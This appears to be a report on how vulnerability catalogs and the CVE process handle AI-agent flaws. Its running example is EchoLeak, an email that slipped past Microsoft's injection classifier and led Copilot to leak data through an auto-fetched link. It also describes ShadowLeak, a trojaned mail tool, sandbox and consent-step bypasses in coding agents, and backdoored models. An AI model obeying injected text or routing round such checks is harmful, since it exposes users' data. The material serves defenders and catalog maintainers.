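# Shared Vulnerability Catalogs for AI Agents

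## What the catalogs record and how they differ

A shared vulnerability catalog is a list, maintained by an organisation, of security flaws, attack methods or failures. It lets people look up a problem and refer to it by the same entry. The best known is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which has numbered individual software flaws since 1999. Newer catalogs cover artificial intelligence, and their entries can be very different kinds of thing. ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, lists attack techniques, while the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) publishes ranked lists of risks. Other catalogs record AI incidents or collect prompts that have broken a model's defences.

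An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a browser, a shell or an email account. Its characteristic security problem is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions that an attacker has placed in the content it reads. The developer's standing instructions, the user's request and any document the agent has fetched all reach the model as one body of text, and the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre attributes prompt injection to this mixing of instructions and data. The attacker can type the instructions straight into the input field (direct injection) or hide them in a web page, document or email that the model will read later (indirect injection). A jailbreak is a related attack in which a prompt gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot without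 tools, because the agent can act on the attacker's instructions, for example by sending email, as well as give a bad answer.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions by searching their mail, files and chats. In January 2025 Aim Labs, Aim Security's research group, found that an outsider could extract data from it by sending an employee a single email. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025), by the group's head, gave the group's own account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) later described each step of the attack and the safeguard that failed there.

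The email read like ordinary business correspondence to a person, so it passed Microsoft's injection classifier. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, its search retrieved the email alongside internal documents. The model then followed the email's instructions and wrote sensitive material into a web address in its answer. The employee's application automatically requested that address through a Microsoft service that the page's security rules allowed, which sent the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking a link. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. Neither Microsoft nor Aim Labs knew of any customer who had lost data this way.

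The features involved are all ordinary. In a post, Willison described EchoLeak as an extended version of an attack that researchers had already found in a dozen products. He calls the underlying combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. An assistant that lacked all three would be safe from this attack but would be of little use for handling mail.

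The catalogs differ in whether they record vulnerabilities, weaknesses, techniques, payloads, or incidents. A vulnerability is a specific flaw in a specific product that lets someone violate its security, such as EchoLeak in Copilot, which Microsoft has fixed. A weakness is a type of mistake that produces vulnerabilities, such as failing to separate data from instructions. Microsoft's fix did not correct that mistake in other companies' assistants. A technique is a method of attack that does not depend on any one product, such as planting text where an assistant's search will find it. A payload is the text or code that carries out the attack, which for EchoLeak was the wording of Aim Labs' email. An incident is an event in which a system failed or was attacked, whether or not anyone identified a vulnerability. It would have been an incident if a thief had used EchoLeak to steal a company's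 files.

Incidents also happen without any vulnerability in the usual sense. MITRE's *ATlAS* (2026) includes a case in which someone impersonated the email company Postmark and published a tool that let agents send mail through Postmark's service. The tool worked as advertised at first, but after it passed 1,000 downloads a week, its publisher released a version that secretly copied every outgoing message to the publisher's own address. The attacker didn't need to exploit a coding mistake because users had installed the tool themselves.

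### The CVE record and what a number is for

EchoLeak is listed as CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation authorised to assign CVE numbers and publish the records, so it wrote the entry on its own product. GCVE (2025), a public database, carries the full record. Microsoft's one-sentence description attributes the disclosure of information to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot". The other fields give the product, a dash in place of a version number, a weakness class, a severity score and a tag marking the product as a service that runs only on its supplier's machines. The record doesn't mention an email or how the data got out. A reader who wants the mechanism has to follow a link to Aim Security's site.

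Judging by the copy in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft's advisory adds little. It states that Microsoft has fully mitigated the flaw, nobody has exploited it, users don't need to do anything, and the CVE number was issued for transparency. Issuing numbers for this reason is a fairly recent policy. Microsoft's *Toward greater transparency* (2024) notes that cloud providers used to keep quiet about flaws that customers did not have to patch, and commits the company to issuing CVE numbers for the critical ones. A customer can learn from such an entry that the flaw existed and is gone, and can press the supplier for details, but has nothing to install and no version to scan for.

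The records are also hard to tell apart. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) describes another Copilot flaw, from October 2025, with the same title, the same score of 9.3 out of 10, the same setting for every component of that score, and an almost identical one-sentence description. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* uses the title again. From these descriptions alone, a reader could not tell whether Microsoft had fixed the same mistake three times or fixed three unrelated mistakes.

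Much of this thinness is by design. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, January 1999) describes the trouble the two MITRE engineers had combining security tools from different vendors. One flaw in NFS, a file-sharing system, had three names in three sources. When they tried to count NFS flaws, one scanner had 13 tests, each citing the same 6 advisories, while two databases returned 20 results and 4. A later paper, *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative* (Martin, Christey and Baker), lists a dozen organisations that in 1998 had a dozen different names for a single flaw in a web phonebook program. Mann and Christey proposed a plain list of names that would link the existing databases "and nothing more". MITRE launched the list, called CVE, in September 1999 with 321 entries. It still links databases today. Vulners' *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*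 (2025) shows EchoLeak under separate European, Chinese and Kaspersky identifiers, linked by its CVE number.

A CVE identifier doesn't indicate how dangerous a flaw is. Mann and Christey left risk out, arguing that it depends on each organisation's network and policies. *RE: The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Aylward, 1999) quotes an early objection from Ted Doty, a tool vendor, that users like to call up, for example, all the high-risk checks for one kind of server, and that CVE had no structure for this. Others have since added risk measures to CVE records, but the measures disagree. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, while analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds severity scores and product data to CVE records, gave it 7.5. Microsoft had judged that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker could alter some data, and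 NVD's analysts accepted neither judgment. A third measure, a statistical forecast of exploitation within 30 days, stood at about 7% in November 2026, higher than for 94% of scored flaws, a year and a half after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

### The same flaw in the other catalogs

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a catalog of types of mistake, and CVE records refer to it. EchoLeak's record has listed two different CWE classes. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an August 2025 copy of the record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists CWE-77, command injection. By February 2026 Microsoft's record listed the broader CWE-74. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) reproduces the definition: a product builds a command or data structure from outside input without neutralising "special elements" that change how the next component interprets it. This fits the later part of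 the attack fairly well, when Copilot's filter failed to recognise one way of writing a link, but it fits the beginning poorly because the email contained ordinary prose with no special characters to remove. Reddy and Gujral note more generally that nobody can sanitise free-form language as strictly as structured input. A developer who relied on the class alone might repair the link filter without fixing the injection.

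OWASP ranks ten main risks in each of two lists, one for language model applications and one for agents. Prompt injection (LLM01) comes first on the applications list, and everyone who has classified EchoLeak puts it in that category, but they differ on which others apply. Ravia found traces of LLM02 and LLM04. Reddy and Gujral, working step by step with the 2023 edition, also used LLM02 but added excessive agency, disclosure of sensitive information and overreliance, for a total of five of the ten categories for one flaw. The list gives a team designing an assistant a reasonable checklist of places to look, but it is less useful for telling one attack from another.

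Ravia complained that categories this wide do not lead to defences. He compared them with the buffer overflow, an old flaw in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it. Once engineers had a separate name for overflows in the stack, a region of memory, they could build a specific protection, the "stack canary", which makes most such attacks impractical. He proposed "LLM scope violation" as a comparably narrow name for cases in which text from outside an organisation makes a model draw on data from inside it. Aim Security sells a product that guards against such violations, so he had a commercial reason to want the category, but his argument about buffer overflows holds regardless.

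MITRE added EchoLeak to ATLAS on 30 June 2026, more than a year after the advisory. Its case study is far more informative than the CVE record. It divides the attack into twelve steps, from writing the email to the eventual harm, and assigns each to a technique that also appears in other cases. A defender can check which steps the organisation's own controls would have stopped. Classifying the steps still involves judgement. MITRE divides *LLM Prompt Injection* into direct, indirect and triggered injections, the last being those set off by a user's action or a system event. The case study classifies EchoLeak as triggered because the attack waited for the employee's question. Ravia called it indirect, and it fits MITRE's definition of *Indirect* equally well, since the prompt reached the model through a separate data channel. A count of indirect injections in ATLAS would therefore miss the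 most famous example. The case study also omits product versions and a severity score, which a patching team would want.

Payload collections come closest to recording the attack itself. Testers run the recorded texts against their own systems, and builders of filters use them as training examples. Ravia blamed part of the failure of Microsoft's classifier on a shortage of good collections of real injections. However, an entry may leave out details that a tester wants. Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools for language model applications, summarises the attack in *EchoLeak Zero-Click Data Exfiltration* but lists no models on which anyone has evaluated it. Even the exact text of the email would be only part of EchoLeak, since the theft also needed Copilot's search, its faulty link filter and a permitted route for sending data out. The same email could fail against another assistant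 for reasons unrelated to how well that assistant resists injection.

Incident registries record harm. The largest, the AI Incident Database, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and an "issue" as a harm that someone anticipates, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). The database had 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Its standard fields cover the date, the system, the organisation that deployed it and the people harmed. EchoLeak would have no entry for people harmed, so it looks like an issue by these definitions. MITRE made the same distinction when it classed its EchoLeak case study as an "Exercise" and the Postmark theft as an "Incident". A risk manager can use such a registry to learn what has gone wrong in practice and for whom. It is less useful for studying technical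 causes, because Krawczyk and colleagues found that the optional classifications, which cover such things as failure mode and the attacker's intent, are mostly blank.

| Kind of catalog | Unit recorded | Example from EchoLeak | Intended user | What the user can do with an entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | One vulnerability in one product | CVE-2025-32711 | Teams that run or patch software | Match advisories, tools and fixes to the same flaw |
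| CWE | A type of mistake | CWE-74, injection | Developers, makers of code scanners | Look for the same mistake in their own code |
| OWASP lists | A broad category of risk | LLM01, prompt injection | Designers of applications and agents | Check a design against the main risks |
| ATLAS | A technique, with case studies | Twelve steps, from writing the email to harm | Threat analysts, attack testers | Find the step at which their defences would act |
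| Payload collection | The text or code of an attack | The wording of the email | Testers, builders of filters | Run it against a system or train a filter on it |
| Incident registry | An event and its harm | None known; at most an "issue" | Risk managers, researchers, regulators | See what has gone wrong, where and for whom |

### Two questions for any catalog

The history of Copilot gives some reason to doubt that a record of past attacks helps against attacks nobody has recorded yet. According to *Trust No AI* (2024), a researcher reported a flaw in Copilot in February 2024 that let a malicious email make the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link. Microsoft fixed it that July. Six months later, Aim Labs had a working version of EchoLeak, which combined the same elements but didn't need the victim to click. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM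 Agent Systems* (2026) describes a third variant, ShadowLeak, in which a crafted email made ChatGPT's research agent send out data from a Gmail inbox. Researchers reported it to OpenAI in June 2025, the month EchoLeak became public. The request came from OpenAI's systems, so a company monitoring its own computers might not have detected it. People in the field knew the pattern well by then, but it still appeared in new products.

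The other question is whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak before the details became public, so they were of no use against Copilot. But Ravia explained the method at length and warned that other assistants with the same design might be open to similar attacks. His explanation reached those assistants' defenders and potential attackers on the same day.

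## Deciding whether an agent flaw gets a CVE number

Microsoft gave EchoLeak a CVE number even though it had already fixed the flaw and customers had nothing to install. Another vendor could have declined to assign one under the same rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose current version took effect on 25 August 2026. Under these rules, a CNA first decides whether a vulnerability exists and then whether to give it a number, and both decisions leave a good deal to the CNA's judgement.

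### What counts as a vulnerability

The CVE Program's definition of a vulnerability covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to read data they shouldn't (confidentiality), change it (integrity) or stop the system working (availability). It also covers "conditions or behaviors" that let someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. This broader wording suits agents, because an agent can send a customer's files to a stranger even when no single line of its code is wrong.

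Several exclusions narrow the definition. Behaviour with no security impact should not count, and neither should risky settings that an authorised user has knowingly switched on. The ability to get past "inherently imperfect" detection should not count either, unless the detection technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation is flawed. Insecure default settings should normally count, but a CNA may excuse defaults that are consistently documented and widely known.

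Documentation can affect whether a flaw keeps its CVE number, as it did for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to flyingpenguin's *Anthropic All Thumbs in Attack on the Security Industry*, a hostile blog post, Phoenix Security confirmed three command injection flaws in the agent's default configuration in spring 2026. Anthropic closed the report as "Informative", but the flaws received CVE numbers. A CNA later withdrew one Claude Code number, CVE-2026-35022. Its stated reason, reproduced by Vulners, was that the program's help text documents the behaviour and warns users to run the non-interactive mode only in directories they trust. Whether a line of help text makes a risk "widely known" is debatable, and a different CNA could reasonably have kept the number.

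Two rules favour assigning numbers. A CNA may not refuse only because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud. If it cannot reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort, it should assign a number so that people can discuss the problem. When a vendor says a vulnerability exists, other CNAs should agree, but no rule tells them to agree when the vendor says there is none.

### Who decides, and what a finder can do

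The CNA with the most appropriate scope gets the first opportunity to assign a CVE number, and this is usually the vendor. OpenAI and Microsoft are CNAs for their own products, and Anthropic became one on 28 July 2026 (Callahan, 2026, *Anthropic’s CNA Designation Marks the Industrialization of Vulnerability Discovery*). The companies that sell many of the best-known agents therefore decide first whether to number flaws in them. The rules recommend but do not require that they number a vulnerability if they have reasonable evidence of it and it is or will become public. A vendor can therefore confirm a flaw and still decline to number it.

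If the flaw is still private, the finder's next step depends on why the vendor refused to assign a number. If the vendor says no vulnerability exists, the finder has to use the CVE Program's dispute procedure. If the vendor accepts that the flaw exists but won't number it, the finder can ask a CNA of last resort, an organisation that handles cases no other CNA will take. A finder who is also a CNA can assign the number directly if the flaw falls within its scope.

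Once a flaw is public, if the vendor refuses to assign a number or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a Root, an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs, must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign a number within a further 72 hours. The rules set no comparable deadline for a private dispute. A finder who wants a number therefore has some reason to publish early, which may be bad for users if the vendor hasn't finished the fix.

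The August 2026 revision added a protection for finders that requires each CNA to offer a way to request a number without terms that restrict assigning it or publishing the record. A vendor that accepts reports only under a restrictive confidentiality agreement gives up its right to decide first whether a flaw gets a number.

An outside CNA can help when the vendor isn't a CNA itself. HiddenLayer, an AI security company, can assign CVE numbers to flaws in other companies' software that no other CNA covers, according to CIO Influence. Under that scope, it can't overrule OpenAI or Microsoft on their own products.

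These routes may be slower than the deadlines suggest. In forum notes published by the CVE Program (2026), Daniel Larson of the US cybersecurity agency CISA described growing queues at the CNAs of last resort. These CNAs often have to decide from incomplete technical information, and overloaded vendors struggle to check the findings in time. A dispute may also never be settled. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025) for 1 October record a disagreement over permanently disputed entries. Some participants wanted a panel to make final rulings, while others preferred to print both positions in the record and let readers decide.

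### The working group on AI

The CVE AI Working Group grew out of a few informal meetings in 2024. That August, board members noted that they had never voted to create it and asked for a charter, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2024). CVE Program records show that by January 2025 the group was drafting a position on AI-related flaws, and by June it had collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs and was writing a playbook for CNAs.

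The board discussed a draft of the playbook in October 2025. The draft covered prompt injection and deserialization bugs, in which a program runs hidden code while loading a model file. The group told the board that most problems arise in applications that use models rather than in the models themselves. Board members had not decided whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post. No final version appears to have followed, and the August 2026 rules have no section on prompt injection.

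The group's most useful distinction is known second-hand, from *No CVE, no problem?*, a post by Keller, a product manager at the security company Zafran. According to Keller, the group separates injections that amount to evading a filter from those that produce a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data. Filter evasion generally doesn't qualify for a CVE, but a security failure can. EchoLeak involved both. Evading Microsoft's classifier would not have earned a CVE number on its own, but exposing internal data could.

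The rules on filters have changed since the group made this distinction. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) made an exception for a product that explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern and failed, so a missed injection could count as a vulnerability because of what the vendor had advertised. The 2026 version bases the exception on whether the technique works at all. This probably protects makers of injection filters that catch most attacks, but if a determined attacker can nearly always get past a filter, a finder could still argue that it is "fundamentally ineffective" and deserves a number.

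### NVIDIA's argument against numbering models

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA takes the working group's observation further and argues that a CVE should nearly always name the framework or the application around it. A framework here is the software that loads and runs a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

NVIDIA's argument starts from the premise that CVEs exist to track discrete, fixable weaknesses that break a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CVE rules are wider, since they include behaviour that violates a security policy and direct CNAs to assign numbers whether or not a fix exists. A downloadable model with a name and a version looks like a product in the ordinary sense, so the definition alone doesn't exclude it.

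NVIDIA's next premise is that a model under attack is working as designed, because it is still turning inputs into outputs. In NVIDIA's view, the fault lies with an application that lets attackers query the model freely or fails to check its output. NVIDIA compares this with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form. The application is at fault for passing the commands to a database that is working correctly.

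This premise would wrongly imply that a program with a buffer overflow has no vulnerability, since that program also executes its instructions exactly as written. The comparison with databases is weak too, because language models have no reliable equivalent to the way databases let developers pass data separately from commands. A database developer who ignores that feature has made an avoidable mistake, but the developer of an email assistant can only limit what the model can access, not guarantee that it will ignore instructions in an email. NVIDIA is right that the application is often the best place to prevent the harm, but the model may still have the flaw.

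The premise that all models share these weaknesses is more persuasive. Any model that attackers can access without restriction is open to hostile prompts and attempts to extract its training data, so a separate number for each model would only repeat what everyone knows. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting AI flaws, partly supports this premise. It notes that AI flaws often affect several models or providers, and cites earlier work arguing that models have no clear line between exploited and unexploited states. The CVE rules treat ordinary software similarly. When there is no secure way to use another product's functionality, a CNA must issue one number for the problem, not one for each affected product.

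But some failures might be specific to one version of a model. Suppose a short phrase reliably made version 3 reveal confidential text from its training data but didn't affect versions 2 and 4. With a CVE number, users would know to avoid version 3. The flaw would then meet NVIDIA's own criteria, which are that the problem is particular to one model and that a number would help people find and remedy it.

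The last premise is that patches belong in the software around the model. The published records largely support this for coding agents, whose vendors have fixed faulty permission checks and sandboxes in new versions. The premise is less convincing when the developer's remedy is to retrain the model, because the fix is then a new set of weights, and a user running the old ones is still exposed.

NVIDIA allows one exception, for a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour. It reasons that the poisoned weights are a discrete object that people can track. This exception weakens the rest of its argument, because a backdoored model also applies its weights as trained, and users remedy the problem by replacing a file. If those facts don't rule out a CVE for a planted flaw, they shouldn't rule one out for an accidental flaw that is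 just as reproducible and specific to one file. A user deciding whether to keep the file has much the same problem in both cases, although NVIDIA could answer that sabotage breaks the integrity of the developer's product and an accident doesn't. A better test than the flaw's location would be whether an entry lets somebody identify the affected version and act on it.

### What users lose without a number

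Keller argues for wider coverage on practical grounds. Without a shared identifier, reports of a flaw are scattered across blogs, code repositories and vendors' advisories, often under different names. Security teams' scanners have no identifier to look for, so an organisation may run an affected product without realising it. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* draws a similar conclusion and calls for standards for AI vulnerabilities to be built into the CVE Program. Both companies sell security products, but the same confusion led Mann and Christey to propose CVE in 1999.

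A CVE number doesn't guarantee that scanners will detect a flaw. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story headlines are scarier than reality* found that scanning technology covered 44% of the Claude CVEs on its list, so a security team that relied on scanning would have missed more than half of them.

Some exposures also don't fit a record built around a product and its versions. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) discusses coding agents that have more authority than their jobs require. The danger comes from a combination of permissions, reachable systems and missing approvals, and it can persist after someone has dealt with each alert. No vendor can patch that combination, because the customer assembled it. The paper proposes treating it as a separate kind of object and fixing it by changing the agent's authority and reach. Organisations running agents have good reason to keep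 their own registers of such exposures, since these are unlikely to get CVE numbers.

### Five cases

A jailbreak of a model with no tools and no access to anyone's data will not normally get a CVE number. The attacker obtains text that the developer wanted to withhold but gains no access to a system. The rules also exclude the evasion of imperfect protections, which refusal training resembles. OpenAI's assignment policy (2025) puts jailbreaks out of scope and directs safety reports to a separate channel. A finder could still argue that the refusals enforce an explicit security policy. The case for a number would be much stronger if the prompt also revealed another customer's conversations.

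An injection that makes a coding agent run commands will usually qualify for a CVE number, provided it defeats a protection the product was supposed to have. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* gives two examples from 2025: CVE-2025-55284 in Claude Code's confirmation step and CVE-2025-55012 in the permission checks of the Zed editor's agent panel. In a later Claude Code flaw, according to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-39861*, neither a command inside the agent's sandbox nor the application outside it could write beyond the workspace on its own, but together they could write anywhere. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10.0, and an attacker who got untrusted text into the model's context could use it to run code outside the sandbox.

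GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a similar failure in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools as CVE-2026-78379. The software asked a person for consent before running Python code, but a crafted prompt could send the request through another tool with the consent step turned off. Amazon fixed it in version 0.8.5. All four CVE numbers identify a failed boundary in the software, although in at least two cases the problem also depended on the model following hostile text. If a user had knowingly disabled the consent step, the same injection might get no number, because the rules don't treat that kind of documented choice as a vulnerability.

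A vendor has the most control over whether a flaw gets a number when it silently repairs an agent that it hosts. Such flaws are eligible, since the rules have a tag for products that exist only as hosted services. But a CNA isn't allowed to number a flaw that it doesn't intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or someone else is expected to publish it. A vendor can therefore avoid issuing a number as long as neither it nor the finder discloses the flaw.

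Microsoft has chosen to assign CVE numbers to critical flaws in its cloud services. OpenAI will "generally not" reserve them for server-side issues, under a policy that covers only flaws found outside its standard internal security work. EchoLeak, an email attack on Microsoft's hosted assistant, has a CVE number, but a flaw like ShadowLeak, a similar attack on OpenAI's, would generally not get one under that policy. OpenAI might defend the policy by saying that customers have nothing to install. If its only reason were that the product runs in the cloud, the policy would conflict with the CVE rules.

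OpenAI decides on bounties and CVE numbers separately, so it can reward someone for reporting a server-side flaw without assigning the flaw a number. Keller cites seven ChatGPT issues that might leak personal data as examples of flaws that typically don't get one. GitLab, whose software customers can install themselves, did assign a CVE number to a prompt injection that a researcher reported through its bounty programme. The record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists the affected versions, so an administrator can check whether an installation needs the update.

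A model file with a planted backdoor may qualify. The rules let a CNA treat a product that someone has modified to become malicious as a vulnerability, but forbid CVE numbers for general-purpose malicious code. A well-known model with tampered weights fits the first description fairly well, while a model that an attacker built to be malicious from the start looks more like malware. The fake Postmark tool falls somewhere between, since its publisher released working versions before adding the theft. If a model file runs hidden code when someone loads it, NVIDIA would assign the CVE to the framework that allowed this.

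If an agent deletes a database by mistake, with no attacker involved, the deletion is an incident and doesn't get a CVE number. The investigation might still reveal a missing permission check that an attacker could exploit, and that flaw would be eligible for one.

### How many AI-related CVEs there are

Published counts for a single year range from four to more than two thousand. The highest comes from *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company TrendAI. They filtered 330,239 CVE records by keyword, had a language model check the matches, and found 6,086 AI-related vulnerabilities from 2018 to 2025, including 2,130 from 2025. The 2025 count was 34.6% higher than the 2024 count and made up 4.42% of all CVEs that year.

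About half of the 6,086 CVEs concern graphics processors and other AI hardware, mostly memory errors in drivers and related software. These matter to data centre operators, but many have little to do with how a model behaves. The most relevant category, agentic AI, rose from 74 CVEs in 2024 to 263 in 2025. Girnus and colleagues also counted 95 CVEs in 2025 for servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. The categories overlap, so adding these figures would count some flaws twice.

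At the other extreme, *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (Jordan, 2025) found 4 CVEs in 2024 and 13 in part of 2025. Jordan searched for flaws in AI frameworks and their implementations and left out most secondary tools. He criticises an earlier count of over 400 for 2024, by the security company Wallarm, for including almost anything connected to an API. But his own list also includes a crash in ASUS AI Suite 3, a utility for tuning computer motherboards, and he classifies only 3 of the 13 entries for 2025 as prompt injections.

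In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, presented at the AISec workshop, Maugeri (2025) sorted about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three categories. These were non-AI, AI supply chain (conventional flaws in the software used to build and run AI) and adversarial AI (attacks directed at the AI itself). One language model agent proposed a category for each record and another criticised the choice. Maugeri then mapped the adversarial records onto a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST.

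About 1.57% of Maugeri's records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Supply chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records, and adversarial flaws made up 0.52%, or around 670 over the whole period. The yearly totals from Girnus and colleagues for 2021 to 2025 add up to about 3.3% of all CVEs, twice Maugeri's share. Girnus and colleagues included graphics hardware, which probably explains much of the difference, although the datasets also differ in size.

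Maugeri recommends that future studies read the full advisories as well as the CVE records. A flaw is hard to classify from a description with as little detail as EchoLeak's. Every CVE count also omits flaws that never received a number, so a vendor that numbers flaws in its hosted services, as Microsoft does for critical ones, will appear to have more of them than a vendor that repairs them without a record.

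## Writing, checking and scoring a record

A CVE record for ordinary software can be short, because an engineer can find the faulty code from the product name and version number. An agent's behaviour also depends on which model it runs, what instructions its developer gave it, which tools it can call and what it has read, so two companies can run the same version of an agent and only one may be exposed. Anyone checking a recorded flaw or judging how serious it is has to know how the agent was set up and what it had read.

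### The fields an agent record needs

In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts from universities and industry to decide what a report of an agent security incident should contain. They found no existing standard and proposed 17 fields. Most of these also suit a vulnerability record, because anyone reproducing a flaw has to rebuild the conditions in which it occurred.

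Several fields separate what the designers allowed from what happened. An agent might have access to twenty tools and use two of them during an attack. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this with Android apps, which often request more permissions than they use. They also separate the autonomy an agent was allowed from the autonomy it had during the attack, since an agent that could act alone may have been waiting for a person's approval. Recording both lets a reader tell whether the attacker broke a limit or stayed within one that was too permissive.

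An attacker can plant a sentence in an agent's long-term memory weeks before the agent acts on it, so a log of the final conversation might contain nothing hostile. The proposed fields therefore cover everything the agent read and wrote, along with the origin of any outside material. A version number is enough for a document collection that the agent can't change, but the reporter should keep a full copy of anything the agent can change. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, which may be too short to capture a gradual attack.

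A record should also identify who was acting, because an agent may use an employee's account or its own, and it may have received its task from another agent. Sometimes no single component is at fault, as in the Claude Code flaw that required both a sandboxed command and the application outside the sandbox. If the record had listed only one of them, defenders would have looked in the wrong place.

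The 17 fields don't include separate ones for the model's version or the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A reporter who follows the advice to save the agent's full context would capture the system prompt anyway. The model version needs its own field because a vendor can replace a hosted model without changing the product's name. The table adds both to a shorter list of fields that a catalog could reasonably ask for.

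| Field | What to write down | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, exact version, sampling settings | The vendor may have changed the model since the test |
| System prompt | The text, or a hash that identifies it | A tester can't tell whether a failed attack met different instructions |
| Tools and permissions | Tools available, tools used, the account they ran under | Nobody can judge what the attacker could reach |
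| Approval | Which actions need a person's consent, and whether someone gave it | A bypassed check looks the same as an absent one |
| Memory | Contents before the attack, and all reads and writes | A test that starts with empty memory may fail |
| Entry route | Where the hostile text came from and how it reached the model | Defenders don't know which channel to guard |
| Effect | The action that broke security, with evidence | A strange answer looks the same as a real breach |
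| Trials | Attempts, successes and dates | One lucky run looks like a reliable attack |

Publishing all of this would create a new leak, because full logs contain customers' messages and the 17 fields include authentication tokens. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company that has a duty to report purely to force its confidential material into the report. They distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the part it discloses, and suggest that public reports use broad categories instead of narrative. Broad categories protect privacy, but the category "hostile email" would leave out most of what made EchoLeak work. A vulnerability catalog would do better to publish the versions, tools and entry route, and let the vendor hold the full logs. For credentials, the record needs to list only the permissions they carried.

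The logs may be unreliable, because a compromised agent could alter them to hide what it did. The reporter should store them somewhere the agent can't write to.

### Showing that a flaw is real when results vary

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same hostile email can succeed on one run and fail on the next. A single failed run therefore proves very little, though one success is enough to show that the attack is possible. The CVE definition doesn't require an exploit to work every time, but a record should give the number of both attempts and successes.

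The finder has to decide before testing what counts as a success, and should choose an effect outside the model. For a data theft, that could be a planted secret arriving at a test server. The model's report that it sent the data isn't good evidence. Each trial needs a fresh session with the same starting memory, or an early success could influence later runs. It also helps to run the task several times without the hostile text, since agents sometimes delete files or email the wrong person even without an attack.

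Suppose the attack succeeds in 7 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 35%, but another 20 trials would probably give a different figure. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 such experiments. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.35), n is the number of trials (20), and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval is about 0.37 plus or minus 0.19, or 18% to 57%. The flaw is clearly real, but this test can't show whether the attack works one time in five or more than half the time.

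Now suppose the vendor releases a fix and the attack fails in all 20 repeat trials. The lower end of the interval is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²), or 3.84 ÷ 23.84, which is about 16%. The fix almost certainly helped, since a split as uneven as 7 successes before and 0 after would occur less than 1% of the time if it had changed nothing. But the results are compatible with an attack that works one time in seven. If the true rate had fallen to 5%, all 20 trials would fail about 36% of the time.

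More trials narrow the range slowly. It takes 73 failures in a row to bring the upper limit below 5%, and 381 to bring it below 1%. Even 1% may be too high for an assistant that reads email from strangers. An attacker who sent a hundred messages, each with an independent 1% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 63% of the time.

The interval accounts only for chance. It assumes that the trials are independent and the rate is steady, so a model update halfway through would make it invalid. It can also be misleading if the finder tried fifty wordings and reported the most successful, because some of that wording's success was probably luck. A fresh set of trials on the chosen wording would correct for this. Even 20 failures with the original wording after the fix don't show that the fix would stop a reworded version.

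### How invented flaws reached the NVD

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account posted a batch of security advisories, many of them about SQLite, a database engine built into many applications. MITRE soon published CVE records based on some of the advisories. Berger, of the security company JFrog, checked six of the SQLite records and found that none described a real flaw (*SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, 2026).

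Anyone who opened the source code could easily see the errors. One advisory placed the flaw in a function that SQLite's developers added in 2025, long after the version it listed as vulnerable. Another cited lines 3555 and 3575 of a file with 2,706 lines. A third listed version 3.51.3 as the fix, but the relevant file hadn't changed in that release. Berger also ran each advisory's sample attack against SQLite with a tool that detects memory errors. Three of the attacks ran normally, and the other three failed before reaching the code they were supposed to break.

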